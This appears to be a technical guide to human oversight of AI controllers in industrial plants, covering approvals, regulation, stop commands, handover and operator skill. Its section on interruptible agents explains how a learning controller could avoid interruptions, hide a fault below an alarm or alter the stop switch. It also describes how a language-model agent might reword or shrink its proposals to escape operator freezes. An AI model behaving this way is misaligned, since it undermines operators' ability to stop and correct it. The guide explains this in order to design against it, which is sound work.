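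Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of automation that does too much. When a pilot selects a different landing runway, some flight computers also delete the height restrictions stored for the descent. That makes sense if the aircraft will now approach from the other direction, but not if the new runway is parallel to the old one. The pilot has approved only the change of runway, doesn't expect the deletion and often doesn't check for it.

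The same thing could happen in the invented plant if the operator approved a cut to 70% feed and the controller also changed the cooling-water temperature. The approval screen should list every setpoint that will change, including any that other software will change as a result. The operator should question any change they didn't expect. The gateway should block any command that isn't on the list.

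Putting the right information on a screen doesn't ensure that the approver notices it. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page containing evidence of an error still missed the evidence, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. In another, from 1999, new clearances loaded into the automation by themselves, so the pilots didn't have to enter them. Those pilots knew less about the current state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a height above the one they were flying at.

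Approvers should probably have to do a little work before authorising slow, serious decisions. Before a restart, the supervisor could type in the reactor temperature and cooling flow from the instruments instead of pressing a button beside figures that the software has filled in. Requiring this for an urgent feed cut would be a mistake, because it would delay the cut and a wrong approval usually loses only some production.

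Olson (1999) found in the doctoral dissertation *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts. A supervisor who sees that an experienced operator has already approved a restart might also be less careful. But low trust in the automation was also associated with poorer detection, so a company can't solve the problem by telling its operators to be suspicious of the AI.

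The experiment tested pilots during a descent, with a conflict planted in every scenario, so it can't show how often a control-room operator would approve a bad proposal. It does show that trained professionals can miss errors in actions they are free to refuse. The validator should therefore check an approved action as strictly as an unapproved one. An operator's approval may let the controller exceed its ordinary limits, but the validator should still check that the reactor stays below its trip temperature.

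Operators can also be held responsible for a system without having the authority to take all the actions needed to control it, which Olson calls a "responsibility-authority double bind". An owner who holds the operator responsible for an overheated reactor has to let the operator stop it. Another problem arises when the operator has the authority to approve a proposal but can't judge it. Olson cites a study in which pilots often followed a flight-planning aid's risky suggestions after the software had failed to consider where a storm was heading. Human approval isn't an effective check in such a case, and the owner would do better to prevent the AI controller from taking the action or improve the automatic checks.

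### What laws and official guidance require

Authorisation requirements for industrial AI differ by country, by industry and by what the AI controller can affect, and no single rule prescribes an authorisation table.

#### The nine-agency guidance

Nine security agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and its Australian counterpart, published voluntary guidance on AI in industrial control on 3 December 2025. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, recommends thresholds for returning to systems without AI, and tells owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. CISA doesn't specify which actions need a person or what rank that person should have.

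The guidance regards humans as ultimately responsible for functional safety. It asks owners to define the roles of everyone who develops, runs or maintains the AI, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an accident. For AI that only makes recommendations, it suggests using the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. It also advises buyers to agree with vendors on the conditions for switching AI features on or off, and to keep the operator in control of the switching. A vendor that can re-enable a feature remotely in effect has authority to approve its use.

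#### The European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An authorisation table is one way to show that it has done so.

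The Act requires two people to confirm a result only when it comes from certain systems that identify people from biometric data, so an industrial plant has to decide for itself whether to require two-person approval.

Whether an AI controller counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on its use. The Act's list includes safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A controller that protects a district heating network could therefore be high-risk. One that only adjusts the feed of a chemical reactor, with separate safety trips below it, may not be. However, AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product can also qualify.

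These duties are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers machines such as pumps and stirrers, but not the chemistry inside the vessel. Like the table for the invented plant, its safety requirements treat stopping and starting differently. A machine's stop control must take priority over its start controls, and restarting after a stop generally requires someone to operate a control deliberately, though a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if that creates no hazard. If a machine's logic changes through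 learning, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe.

#### American nuclear plants

US nuclear rules are the most explicit about who may do what, and a recent addition covers automatic changes in power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has created a new licensing route for commercial reactors, known as Part 53. According to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, it is optional and took effect on 29 April 2026. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets out the permissions for plants under that route:

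| Action | Who or what must be involved |
|---|---|
| Moving the reactor's controls | A licensed operator, with limited exceptions |
| Moving other equipment that may affect reactor power | A licensed operator monitoring the plant |
| Following changes in electricity demand automatically | A protection system, an automated control system or a licensed operator able to refuse at once |
| Altering the core, in most cases | A licensed supervisor on the spot, with no other duties during the work |
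| Departing from the licence in an emergency | A senior or generally licensed operator, who must approve it beforehand |

The third row describes load following, in which a plant changes its output automatically in response to outside signals. The rule requires a means of immediately refusing any demand that could challenge safe operation or that the condition of the equipment rules out, but it doesn't require a person to approve each change. If a protection system refuses the demands, its settings must be more conservative than the plant's other reactor protection settings, so that it acts earlier.

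This resembles the arrangement for feed cuts in the invented plant, where the AI controller acts within limits and the validator can refuse. The paragraph on load following doesn't mention AI. A designer who wanted a learned model to refuse demands would still have to show that it did so reliably and keep it separate from whatever issues them.

No authorisation table can list every emergency, so the last row covers unforeseen ones. A nuclear plant may depart from its licence if the action is immediately needed to protect the public and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent. The older rules for existing reactors contain a similar provision. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that the departure needs approval from at least a licensed senior operator. eCFR defines a senior operator as someone licensed both to move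 the controls and to direct other licensed operators. This lets a qualified person who is likely to be in the control room decide without waiting for head office. An industrial plant could similarly let the shift supervisor approve an unlisted action that makes the plant safer, with a written explanation afterwards, but the AI controller should have no such exception.

Existing reactors hold licences under the older Part 50, which does not currently allow load following (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). Their operators therefore can't rely on the permission in Part 53 to let an automatic system follow the grid. That could change, since on 1 July the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of its reactor licensing rules. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the proposal covers both parts and that the NRC hopes to consider a final version around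 the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

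## Giving the operator a way to stop the system

During the AI trial at the Yokkaichi distillation column, operators phoned to ask whether they were allowed to stop the controller. They also needed to know what would happen if they did. "Stop" can mean that the AI controller stops acting on the plant or that the plant itself shuts down, and during a fault these can have opposite effects. The control room therefore needs a separate command for each.

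### Five commands and what each leaves running

| Command | What it stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Pause new actions | The AI controller starts nothing new | The plant, the controller's monitoring and any change already under way |
| Freeze setpoints | Every change from the controller, including half-finished ones | The plant, at the setpoints of that moment |
| Return to conventional control | The controller's access to the setpoints | The plant, on setpoints from the operator or from fixed logic |
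| Controlled stop | Production, in a planned sequence | Stirrer, cooling and instruments |
| Emergency stop | Dangerous equipment, as fast as it can safely stop | Anything that prevents a further hazard, such as the cooling pump |

The interlocks, trips and relief valves stay in force under all five.

Suppose a cooling fault in the invented plant has cut heat removal to 1,500 kW, and the AI controller has at once begun to lower the feed from 100% to 70% at 5 points a minute. After two minutes the feed is at 90% and the reactor is 1.2 K above normal. The operator doesn't trust the cut and freezes the setpoints. At 90% feed the reactor keeps warming by 0.45 K a minute, as it did when the 10-point limit halted the cut:

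Time until the trip = (15 − 1.2) ÷ 0.45 = about 31 minutes

The AI has stopped, and the reactor is now heading for a trip that the feed cut would have prevented. The other commands, given at the same moment, lead to these results:

| Command | Feed | Reactor temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Pause new actions | Continues down to 70% | Peaks 1.9 K above normal |
| Freeze setpoints | Stays at 90% | Trips about 33 minutes after the fault |
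| Return to conventional control, with the old feed setpoint | Goes back to 100% | Trips about 20 minutes after the fault |
| Return to conventional control, with the fixed ramp | Continues down to 70% | Peaks 1.9 K above normal |
| Controlled stop at 20 points a minute | Falls to zero | Peaks 1.4 K above normal |
| Emergency stop | Falls to zero at once | Peaks 1.2 K above normal |

Freezing the controller's output is useful when the plant is steady and nobody understands what the controller is doing. During a fault, the freeze button should show operators what will happen if they press it, for example "Hold feed at 90%. Reactor will trip at about 14:33."

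Returning to conventional control can have opposite effects, depending on which setpoints take over. Google's cooling system returned gradually to a neutral state, and the reactor's setpoints need to be chosen just as deliberately. The fixed ramp to 70% should therefore run in the conventional control system, so that it remains available when the AI is disconnected.

The last row of the table is slightly optimistic because the invented reactor stops making heat as soon as its feed stops. A real reactor would still hold unreacted material. Five minutes' worth of full feed could release 600,000 kJ, enough to warm the vessel by 15 K without cooling. An emergency stop that also cut power to the cooling pump could therefore let the reactor reach its trip temperature. The trip would not help, because it works by shutting off the feed, which would already be off.

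### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by how they affect the power supply to the motors and other parts that drive the machine. Schneider Electric gives the definitions of categories 0 and 1, and JVL's motor manual *Integrated Servo Motors MAC050* gives the definition of category 2.

| Category | Power to the machine | A feed pump as an example | Can it be an emergency stop? |
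|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | The pump coasts to rest | Yes |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | The drive slows the pump, then loses power | Yes |
| 2 | Stays on after the machine has stopped | The drive holds the pump at zero speed | No |

According to JVL, a risk assessment determines whether an emergency stop should be category 0 or category 1. Category 2 suits a short pause in production, but it leaves the power on, so a control fault could restart the machine. In its guide to the older Machinery Directive, the European Commission gives this risk as the reason the control system must monitor any stop that leaves the power on.

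A category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, isn't always the safest. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* describes a mill that rolls metal sheet under high tension. A category 0 stop leaves the sheet under tension, and it may break. A category 1 stop lowers the tension at a set rate before cutting the power.

The categories apply only to the machinery an emergency stop acts on, which need not be the whole plant. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the emergency stop standard ISO 13850, lets each stop button cover a predetermined section of the machinery. The Commission's guide adds that some functions, such as cooling and dust extraction, must keep running where safety requires it. In the invented plant, the control-room button should stop the feed pump but not the cooling pump.

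ISO also requires that people be able to decide to press the button without considering the effects, so the designer has to consider them beforehand. For example, a fitter whose sleeve catches in the stirrer's drive needs a button that stops the stirrer, even though the reaction depends on mixing. That button should also shut off the feed, or unreacted material will build up in the vessel.

By this test, freezing the setpoints can't serve as an emergency stop, because its effect depends on the state of the plant. Emergency stops are usually red on a yellow background, so buttons that only disconnect the AI should look different.

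### Keeping the stop path separate

An operator may want to stop the AI controller because its software has hung. If a hung server is the reason for 1 in 5 attempts to stop the controller, a stop button that runs on the same server will fail in at least 1 in 5 attempts. A stop button can fail in the same way if it depends on a shared network that is overloaded or a display that has frozen. An intruder who has taken over the controller could also block any stop command that passes through it.

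Each command needs a path that still works in the emergency it is for. A pause can go through the AI controller's own software, as long as the operator has a stronger command to use if the pause fails. The commands to freeze and to return to conventional control should operate a switch in the control system that blocks all writes from the AI, whether or not the AI responds. The emergency stop should have its own wiring to the equipment. Engineers commonly run a current through the button's closed contacts, so that a broken wire stops the equipment, as pressing the button would, rather than leaving the operator with a button that doesn't work.

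The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given a stop command. Losing power or the network connection must not create a hazard. If a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls.

The Commission's guide explains that giving stop commands priority over start commands prevents one operator's start command from overriding another's stop command, and keeps the stop working if a start control has jammed. An AI controller that keeps resending "feed 100%" after an error acts like a jammed start control. The control system should discard such messages until a person reconnects the controller.

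The control system still needs to signal the AI controller when someone has stopped the AI, so that the AI's messages and records stay correct. This signal can be one-way, without giving the AI any means of releasing the stop.

### Why releasing the stop must not restart anything

Under ISO rules, an emergency stop stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and start commands have no effect on the stopped equipment until then. The reset only allows a restart. To start the machine, someone must use the normal start control, which in the hypothetical plant also requires the shift supervisor's approval.

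*When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, by the safety equipment maker Pilz, explains that people may reset an emergency stop only at the device where it was pressed, not from a higher-level control centre. Whoever goes there can see whether a worker's sleeve is still caught in the drive, which neither an operator at a distant screen nor the AI controller can see.

Software can also restart the system in a less visible way. When the operator stops the reactor, the feed setpoint may still read 90% and the AI controller's next request may be waiting in a queue. If power returns to the pump, the control loop could immediately start restoring the old flow. The stop should therefore set the feed setpoint to zero and empty the queue. After a freeze, or when a lost network connection returns, the controller should make a new proposal from current readings rather than resume an old ramp.

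### A controller that learns from interruptions

A stop button with its own wiring works regardless of what the AI controller has learned. But if the controller keeps learning, repeated stops can change how it behaves between stops.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that learns by maximising a reward. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because the outside work matters more. But half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. These interruptions reduce the average reward for outside work to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to change the task.

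Suppose operators in the invented plant disconnect a learning controller whenever the temperature alarm sounds, and the controller is rewarded for production. It might learn to keep the temperature just below the alarm setting, which could hide a growing fault such as the slowly blocked cooler. If it had access to the alarm setting or the stop switch, it might learn to change those instead.

Simple remedies don't reliably work. An engineer could turn off learning whenever someone presses the button, but the agent still collects less reward in total if this ends the training run, as *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to bias the result. *Enter the Matrix* instead proposes techniques adapted from attacks on machine learning systems.

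Their own approach treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions:

Actual behaviour = θ × I × interruption policy + (1 − θ × I) × learned policy

*I* is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and the interruption policy is what the agent must do when interrupted, such as lowering the feed. θ is the probability that a requested interruption takes effect. It starts below 1 so that the agent can still try every action, and rises towards 1 during training.

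An agent is safely interruptible if, for every choice of *I* and interruption policy, some such schedule for θ makes this gap shrink to zero:

Gap = value of the best policy − value of the learned policy

Both values assume no further interruptions, so the agent must learn to act as well as it would if nobody interrupted it again. It therefore has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

#### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

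Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the value of each action and improve the estimates with experience. If a reward one step later counts half as much as an immediate one, their rules are:

Q-learning: value = reward + 0.5 × value of the best next action

Sarsa: value = reward + 0.5 × value of the next action actually taken

An example adapted from Orseau and Armstrong's proof shows the difference. A plant earns 1 point for each step at high output and 0.9 at low output. After every step at high output, the operator forces it back to low output, and that step earns nothing. Late in training, when θ is close to 1, the two methods arrive at these values for a plant now at low output:

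| Next action | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Go to high output | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45 |
| Stay at low output | 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 | 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.8 |

Q-learning keeps choosing high output because it uses the value of staying there, which is 2 without interruptions, even though the operator almost never allows it to stay. Sarsa uses the value of the forced step, which is only 0.9, so it learns to stay at low output, where nobody interrupts it. Without interruptions, that choice would be worth 1.8 instead of 2, and this difference never disappears.

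Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with one change. When someone interrupts the agent, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one it was forced to take. They prove that this version, Safe-Sarsa, meets the definition.

### What the proof assumes

For Q-learning, the proof requires a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. A reactor doesn't meet the reachability condition if a vessel can burst, because no control action can undo the burst. Trying every feed rate during a cooling fault would also be too dangerous on a real reactor, so this kind of learning belongs in a simulator.

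The schedule for θ is another reason to keep it there, because a stop button on a real plant must not be designed so that some presses have no effect. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, θ is 1 − *c* ÷ log(*t*), where *t* is the number of steps and *c* is a constant no larger than 1. If *c* is 1, about 7% of presses would still have no effect after a million steps, which is nine and a half years for a controller that acts every five minutes. A smaller *c* reduces that share but gives the agent fewer chances to explore.

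The definition also assumes that the reward is correct. If the operator keeps interrupting because the reward leaves something out, such as wear on a pump, an agent that learns nothing from the interruptions will keep wearing out the pump. Engineers then have to correct the reward themselves, and the record of interruptions can help them find what is missing.

Planned interruptions remain an open problem. An agent told in advance that it will be interrupted at 2 a.m. should leave the plant in a suitable state beforehand, and Orseau and Armstrong say this may need a completely different solution. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition of safe interruptibility to several agents that learn together, which is closer to the situation in a plant like Fadhili.

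### Language-model agents

The proof doesn't cover language-model agents, which developers often train with policy gradient methods. These methods adjust the policy directly according to the rewards it earns. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists both these methods and Sarsa as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes fixes this. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all such methods can be fixed easily.

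A language model can also respond to interruptions without further training. Suppose its prompt includes the plant's log, which shows that the operator froze the setpoints after each of the last three 2-point cuts. The model may propose 1-point cuts next, or describe the cut differently in its message. It may have inferred correctly that the operator wants gentler changes, or it may have found a way to avoid a freeze. Engineers can't distinguish these cases using a theorem about how estimates change during training, but they can test for the difference by running the same fault with and without the interruptions in the log and comparing the proposals.

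The original problem returns if a supplier later retrains the model on plant records, because the forced actions become part of its training data. The records should mark every action that came from the operator or the fallback logic, so the supplier doesn't treat it as the model's own. Between updates, the plant can run a fixed version of the model, which doesn't learn from interruptions.

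## Handing control to the operator

Handover is the transfer of active control from the AI controller to an operator or to conventional control. It may follow a fault that the controller's rules don't cover, a lost connection or an operator's decision to disconnect the controller. In each case someone who has been watching for hours starts running a plant that may already be in trouble. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people take over from automation mostly when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than in normal running, but the automation has left them little chance to practise.

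### A handover in seven steps

Suppose a partial cooling fault has cut heat removal in the example plant to 1,500 kW, and the AI controller has lowered the feed to 70%. The repair will take until evening, so the operator has to take over.

| Step | What happens in the plant | When the step is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilise | The controller holds the feed at 70% | The temperature has moved by less than 0.5 K in ten minutes |
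| Announce | A distinct sound and a screen message give notice of the transfer | The operator presses "seen" |
| Brief | The operator reads the decision summary and a list of settings that differ from usual | The operator has compared the feed and cooling flow with the instruments |
| Confirm acceptance | The operator taps a badge and presses "I have control" | The screen shows the operator's name |
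| Transfer outputs | The control system blocks the controller's commands and keeps its current setpoints | The feed and the cooling have not moved |
| Keep watching | The controller compares the plant with its predictions and may warn, but not act | 30 minutes pass without a warning |
| Record | The log stores the times, the name and every setting | Immediately |

The controller has to stay in charge until the operator accepts control, and if nobody accepts, the plant goes to its fallback state. If the controller gave up control as soon as it announced the handover and the operator was out of the room, nobody would be running the plant. Pilots avoid this problem by saying aloud who has the controls and waiting for the other pilot to confirm.

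When an operator starts the handover by pressing the disconnect button, they should get control at once and read the briefing afterwards, because taking control must not depend on the AI controller doing anything. The software that runs the handover should be in the control system, since a crashed controller can't carry out any of the steps.

Some emergencies leave too little time for a handover. In the complete cooling failure described earlier, an operator who accepted control after three minutes would have two left before the trip, and the main effect would be to make the operator nominally responsible for the shutdown. The operator should instead use the time before the trip to prepare for what follows it.

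Once the operator has control, the controller must not take it back by itself. The patent *Automated drilling controller including safety logic* describes a switch placed between the learned algorithms and the rig. The switch disconnects the algorithms when communication breaks or the driller orders it, and only a person can reconnect them.

### Switching without a jump

When control changes hands, a valve can suddenly move because the new controller calculates a different position from the old one. Most conventional loops use a proportional-integral controller, which adds two terms:

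Output = gain × error + integral term

Here the output is the opening of a cooling valve, and the error is the measured temperature minus the setpoint. The proportional term responds to the present error. The integral term keeps growing or shrinking while any error remains, so the loop eventually reaches the valve position that holds the temperature at the setpoint.

Suppose an AI controller has been moving the cooling valve directly, as the one at Yokkaichi does. The cooler is dirty, so the valve is 80% open instead of the usual 50%. The cooling removes 2,000 kW and the temperature is steady at 2 K above its setpoint. The conventional loop on standby has a gain of 4 percentage points per kelvin, and its integral term is still at 50%. If it takes over like this, the valve jumps:

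Output = 4 × 2 + 50 = 58%

The valve closes by 22 points while the reactor needs all its cooling. If heat removal is proportional to the valve opening, it falls to 1,450 kW and the reactor starts warming by about 0.8 K a minute. The control loop reopens the valve as the error grows, but with a typical integral time of ten minutes, the temperature reaches about 4.7 K above the setpoint before it starts to fall.

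To prevent the jump, the control system sets the integral term so that the output is the same before and after the switch:

Integral term = current output − gain × error = 80 − 4 × 2 = 72%

Output after the switch = 4 × 2 + 72 = 80%

The valve stays where it is, then opens by about 0.8 points in the first minute as the loop begins to remove the remaining error. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. The standby loop should recalculate its integral term continuously, because there will be no warning if the AI controller fails.

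Letting the standby loop's integral term run freely is no better than leaving it at its old value. With a steady error of 2 K, it would grow from 50% to 98% in an hour. The calculated output would then be 106%, and at the switchover the valve would open fully and overcool the reactor.

The setpoint must also match. In the invented plant, the AI controller normally changes only setpoints, so the conventional loops never switch off. However, an old feed setpoint of 100% would still undo the cut after the handover, as it does in a careless return to conventional control. Adjusting the integral term prevents a jump at first, but the feed then climbs over the next few minutes, which is easier to overlook. The control system should copy the current setpoint to the operator's screen before it transfers control.

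A smooth transfer also passes to the operator any mistake the AI controller has made, such as a feed left at a harmful value. The validator should therefore check the settings before the handover. If they fail, conventional logic should bring the plant to its fallback state at a limited rate before the handover takes place.

### Safe modes in automated drilling

A drilling rig can't simply stop when its automation fails. If the pumps stop, the drilling fluid thickens into a gel, and restarting them too fast can cause a pressure surge that fractures the rock. But a driller who has only been watching can't be expected to take over a moving drill string in a few seconds.

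A third option is safe mode management, which *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* includes as the last of three protections, after limits on each command and automatic responses to drilling problems. One software module tracks what the rig is doing. If equipment or communication fails, or an automatic recovery doesn't work, another module chooses actions that suit the situation. These actions put the well in a state that should not get worse immediately, so that the driller has time to work out what is happening.

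An obstruction that grips the drill string shows how the rig gets there:

1. The load on the hook exceeds the highest value the system expects for the current depth and conditions.
2. The system moves the string the opposite way. A long string stretches, so the top has to travel far enough for the drill bit to move too.
3. It moves the string up and down while pumping and rotating, to clear whatever is blocking the hole.
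4. If the loads stay normal, drilling continues. If they are excessive or erratic, the system enters a safe mode.

The driller therefore receives a problem that the automation has already failed to solve. The briefing should list the attempted fixes, or the driller may spend the first few minutes repeating them.

One fixed safe state wouldn't work for every problem. For example, when debris blocks the space around the drill string, the system stops the pumps if no fluid can get through, and otherwise looks for a lower flow the well can tolerate. Drillers know many such details from experience. In *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective*, Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen (2023) use two drilling automation projects to stress that designers need to understand the work itself.

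Cayeux, Mihai and colleagues detailed the method in *A Technical Approach to Safe Mode Management* (2021). The paper was billed in the *Drilling Automation* conference session as the first discussion of a technical approach to the problem.

Mihai and her co-authors at the Norwegian Research Centre returned to the subject in a 2026 article on human oversight, which Havtil summarises. In two of its three "what if" scenarios, someone may have to take over from the automation:

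- An autonomous system drills on the basis of uncertain data, and the driller can't see enough of its reasoning to intervene in time.
- An AI system manages the pressure in the well while the operator supervises. The operator loses track of the situation because the basis for the system's decisions is not visible enough.

A safe mode could help in the first two scenarios if something triggers it. It does little in the third, where a language model produces a faulty drilling plan, because the error enters before drilling starts. The scenarios illustrate how an incident might develop, so they can't be used to estimate how often incidents would occur.

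Mihai also says that systems from different suppliers may assess the same situation differently, and that software should detect and flag such conflicts. This makes the word "manual" on a screen ambiguous during a handover. If the drilling system hands over control but a separate pressure system keeps acting, the driller needs to know which parts of the well are still under automatic control.

A safe state is also temporary, and the designer has to work out how long it lasts. In the invented plant, 70% feed makes 1,400 kW of heat, which 1,500 kW of cooling can remove indefinitely. But if dirt is reducing the cooling by 10 kW a minute, the 100 kW margin is gone after ten minutes. The reactor then warms faster and faster and trips about 45 minutes later. The screen should therefore show an estimate of the time left before the trip, starting at 55 minutes, and keep it updated.

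### How well people take over after watching

Safe mode management assumes that people who supervise automation lose track of the process. Havtil's *Automation and autonomous systems* accepts that a more supervisory role can have this effect and treats support for the transition to manual control as a safety factor. Cayeux, Macpherson and colleagues (2023), in *Drilling Systems Automation*, warn that even automated advice can reduce a driller's awareness. The size of the effect is disputed, as is whether it applies to experienced operators in a real control room.

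Most of the evidence that more automation improves performance while the automation works, and worsens performance when it fails, comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, and a system counted as more automated if it took on more of the work or a later stage of it, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the information.

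The meta-analysis measured each relationship on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the measure always rose with the degree of automation:

| Measure | Average relationship | Chance of a result this strong if automation made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 | 0.05% |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | −0.34 | 3% |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 5% |

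The benefit in routine work is much better established than the harm after a failure. Only nine of the experiments contributed to the result for manual performance. In five, people did worse after more automation, in two there was no difference, and in two they did slightly better. The percentages also come from one-sided tests, which test only for an effect in the expected direction and so make it easier to find.

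The harm seemed most likely where the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. An AI controller that proposes or makes setpoint changes is already choosing actions.

Jamieson and Skraaning tested the same predictions on experienced operators in a nuclear plant simulator, and reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) that the trade-off did not appear. The automation helped the operators run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. Each crew worked without automation and with three different degrees of it. When a valve failed to close, crews handled the failure no worse with more automation, and they scored higher on the study's measure of awareness.

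The two pieces of research differ in nearly every respect that matters here:

| | Meta-analysis | Nuclear simulator study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Mostly simplified versions of real work | Realistic procedures on a full simulated plant |
| Participants | Few professionals in complex settings | Experienced operators, eight crews in each condition |
| What failed | The automation | A valve, while the automation kept working |
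| Routine performance | Measured | Not measured |
| Awareness | Various measures, including knowledge of the current situation | Knowledge of which plant readings matter most |

Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings. Their strongest argument is that a valve failure doesn't test what happens when the automation itself fails. Automation that helps operators manage a fault might well improve their response as long as it keeps working. They also object that operators can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

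The small number of crews is another weakness. If more automation worsened performance by half the standard deviation of the effect across crews, a simple comparison of eight crews would detect it only about 1 time in 4. Operators also reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because measured performance showed no such effect.

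The disagreement is partly about method. In a reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in a complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. An experiment by Balfe et al., reported in *Impact of Automation*, offers some support for automation in complex work. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted periods, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. However, a middle level already provided much of the benefit.

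The meta-analysis is more relevant to what happens in a handover, when the AI controller stops and a person has to continue without it, but the simulator study tested more relevant participants. The simulator results support leaving a working procedure aid switched on during a plant fault, but don't show that operators can manage when they lose the aid. Until someone tests experienced operators with automation that fails, the designer should assume that they need time and a briefing. If they don't, the plant will run at reduced load for a few minutes longer than necessary.

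### An autopilot that hid a fault

An aviation accident shows how automation can make a takeover harder by compensating well for a fault. On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The engines on the left pushed the nose to the right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot didn't control the rudder, so it kept the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left.

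While the crew dealt with the engine, the aircraft lost speed and the autopilot reached the limit of how much it could correct. The captain then disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose. The aircraft rolled to the right and fell more than 30,000 feet in about two and a half minutes before the crew regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two people suffered serious injuries.

The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the captain had been preoccupied with the engine and had not monitored the flight instruments properly. It named his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The design also made the problem harder to notice, because the autopilot kept the aircraft nearly level for as long as it could, leaving the angle of the control wheel as the clearest sign of trouble. When the captain took over, the aircraft needed a large correction that he didn't know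 about.

A chemical plant changes more slowly than an aircraft, but its control loops hide faults in the same way. Suppose the invented reactor's cooling valve is normally 50% open and would remove 4,000 kW if fully open. Dirt then reduces that capacity by 10 kW a minute, and the loop opens the valve to compensate:

| Minutes since the dirt began to build up | Valve opening | Temperature above normal |
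|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 K |
| 100 | 67% | 0 K |
| 150 | 80% | 0 K |
| 200 | 100% | 0 K |
| 220 | 100% | 3 K |
| 245 | 100% | 15 K, and the reactor trips |

A temperature alarm at 3 K would leave the operator 25 minutes, whereas escalating when the valve reaches 80%, while the temperature is still normal, would leave 95 minutes. The system should therefore escalate when the effort needed to hold the plant steady keeps growing, as well as when a measurement crosses a limit.

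The trigger also needs to account for speed, since a fast fault could take the valve from 80% to fully open in a minute. Dividing the remaining travel by the current rate gives an estimate of the time left. At 80% the valve is opening by about 0.32 percentage points a minute, which gives an estimate of 62 minutes until it is fully open, but it actually takes 50 because the valve opens faster as the cooler gets dirtier.

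Hot weather also makes the valve open wider, because it warms the cooling water, so a fixed threshold on the valve opening would produce false escalations every summer. Comparing the actual opening with the opening expected for that day's feed and water temperature avoids most of them.

The briefing should list every setting that differs from usual, as the same figures show. If an operator took over after 200 minutes and returned the valve to its familiar 50%, the cooling would remove only 1,000 kW. The reactor would warm by 1.5 K a minute and trip in ten minutes. A bumpless transfer keeps the valve open during the switch, but the operator needs the briefing to know not to move it back afterwards.

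### Keeping the skill to take over

Real handovers are too rare to serve as practice. If the invented plant has two handovers a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew gets one about every two and a half years. At Yokkaichi, anyone who joined after the AI took over may never have needed to set the column's valves by hand.

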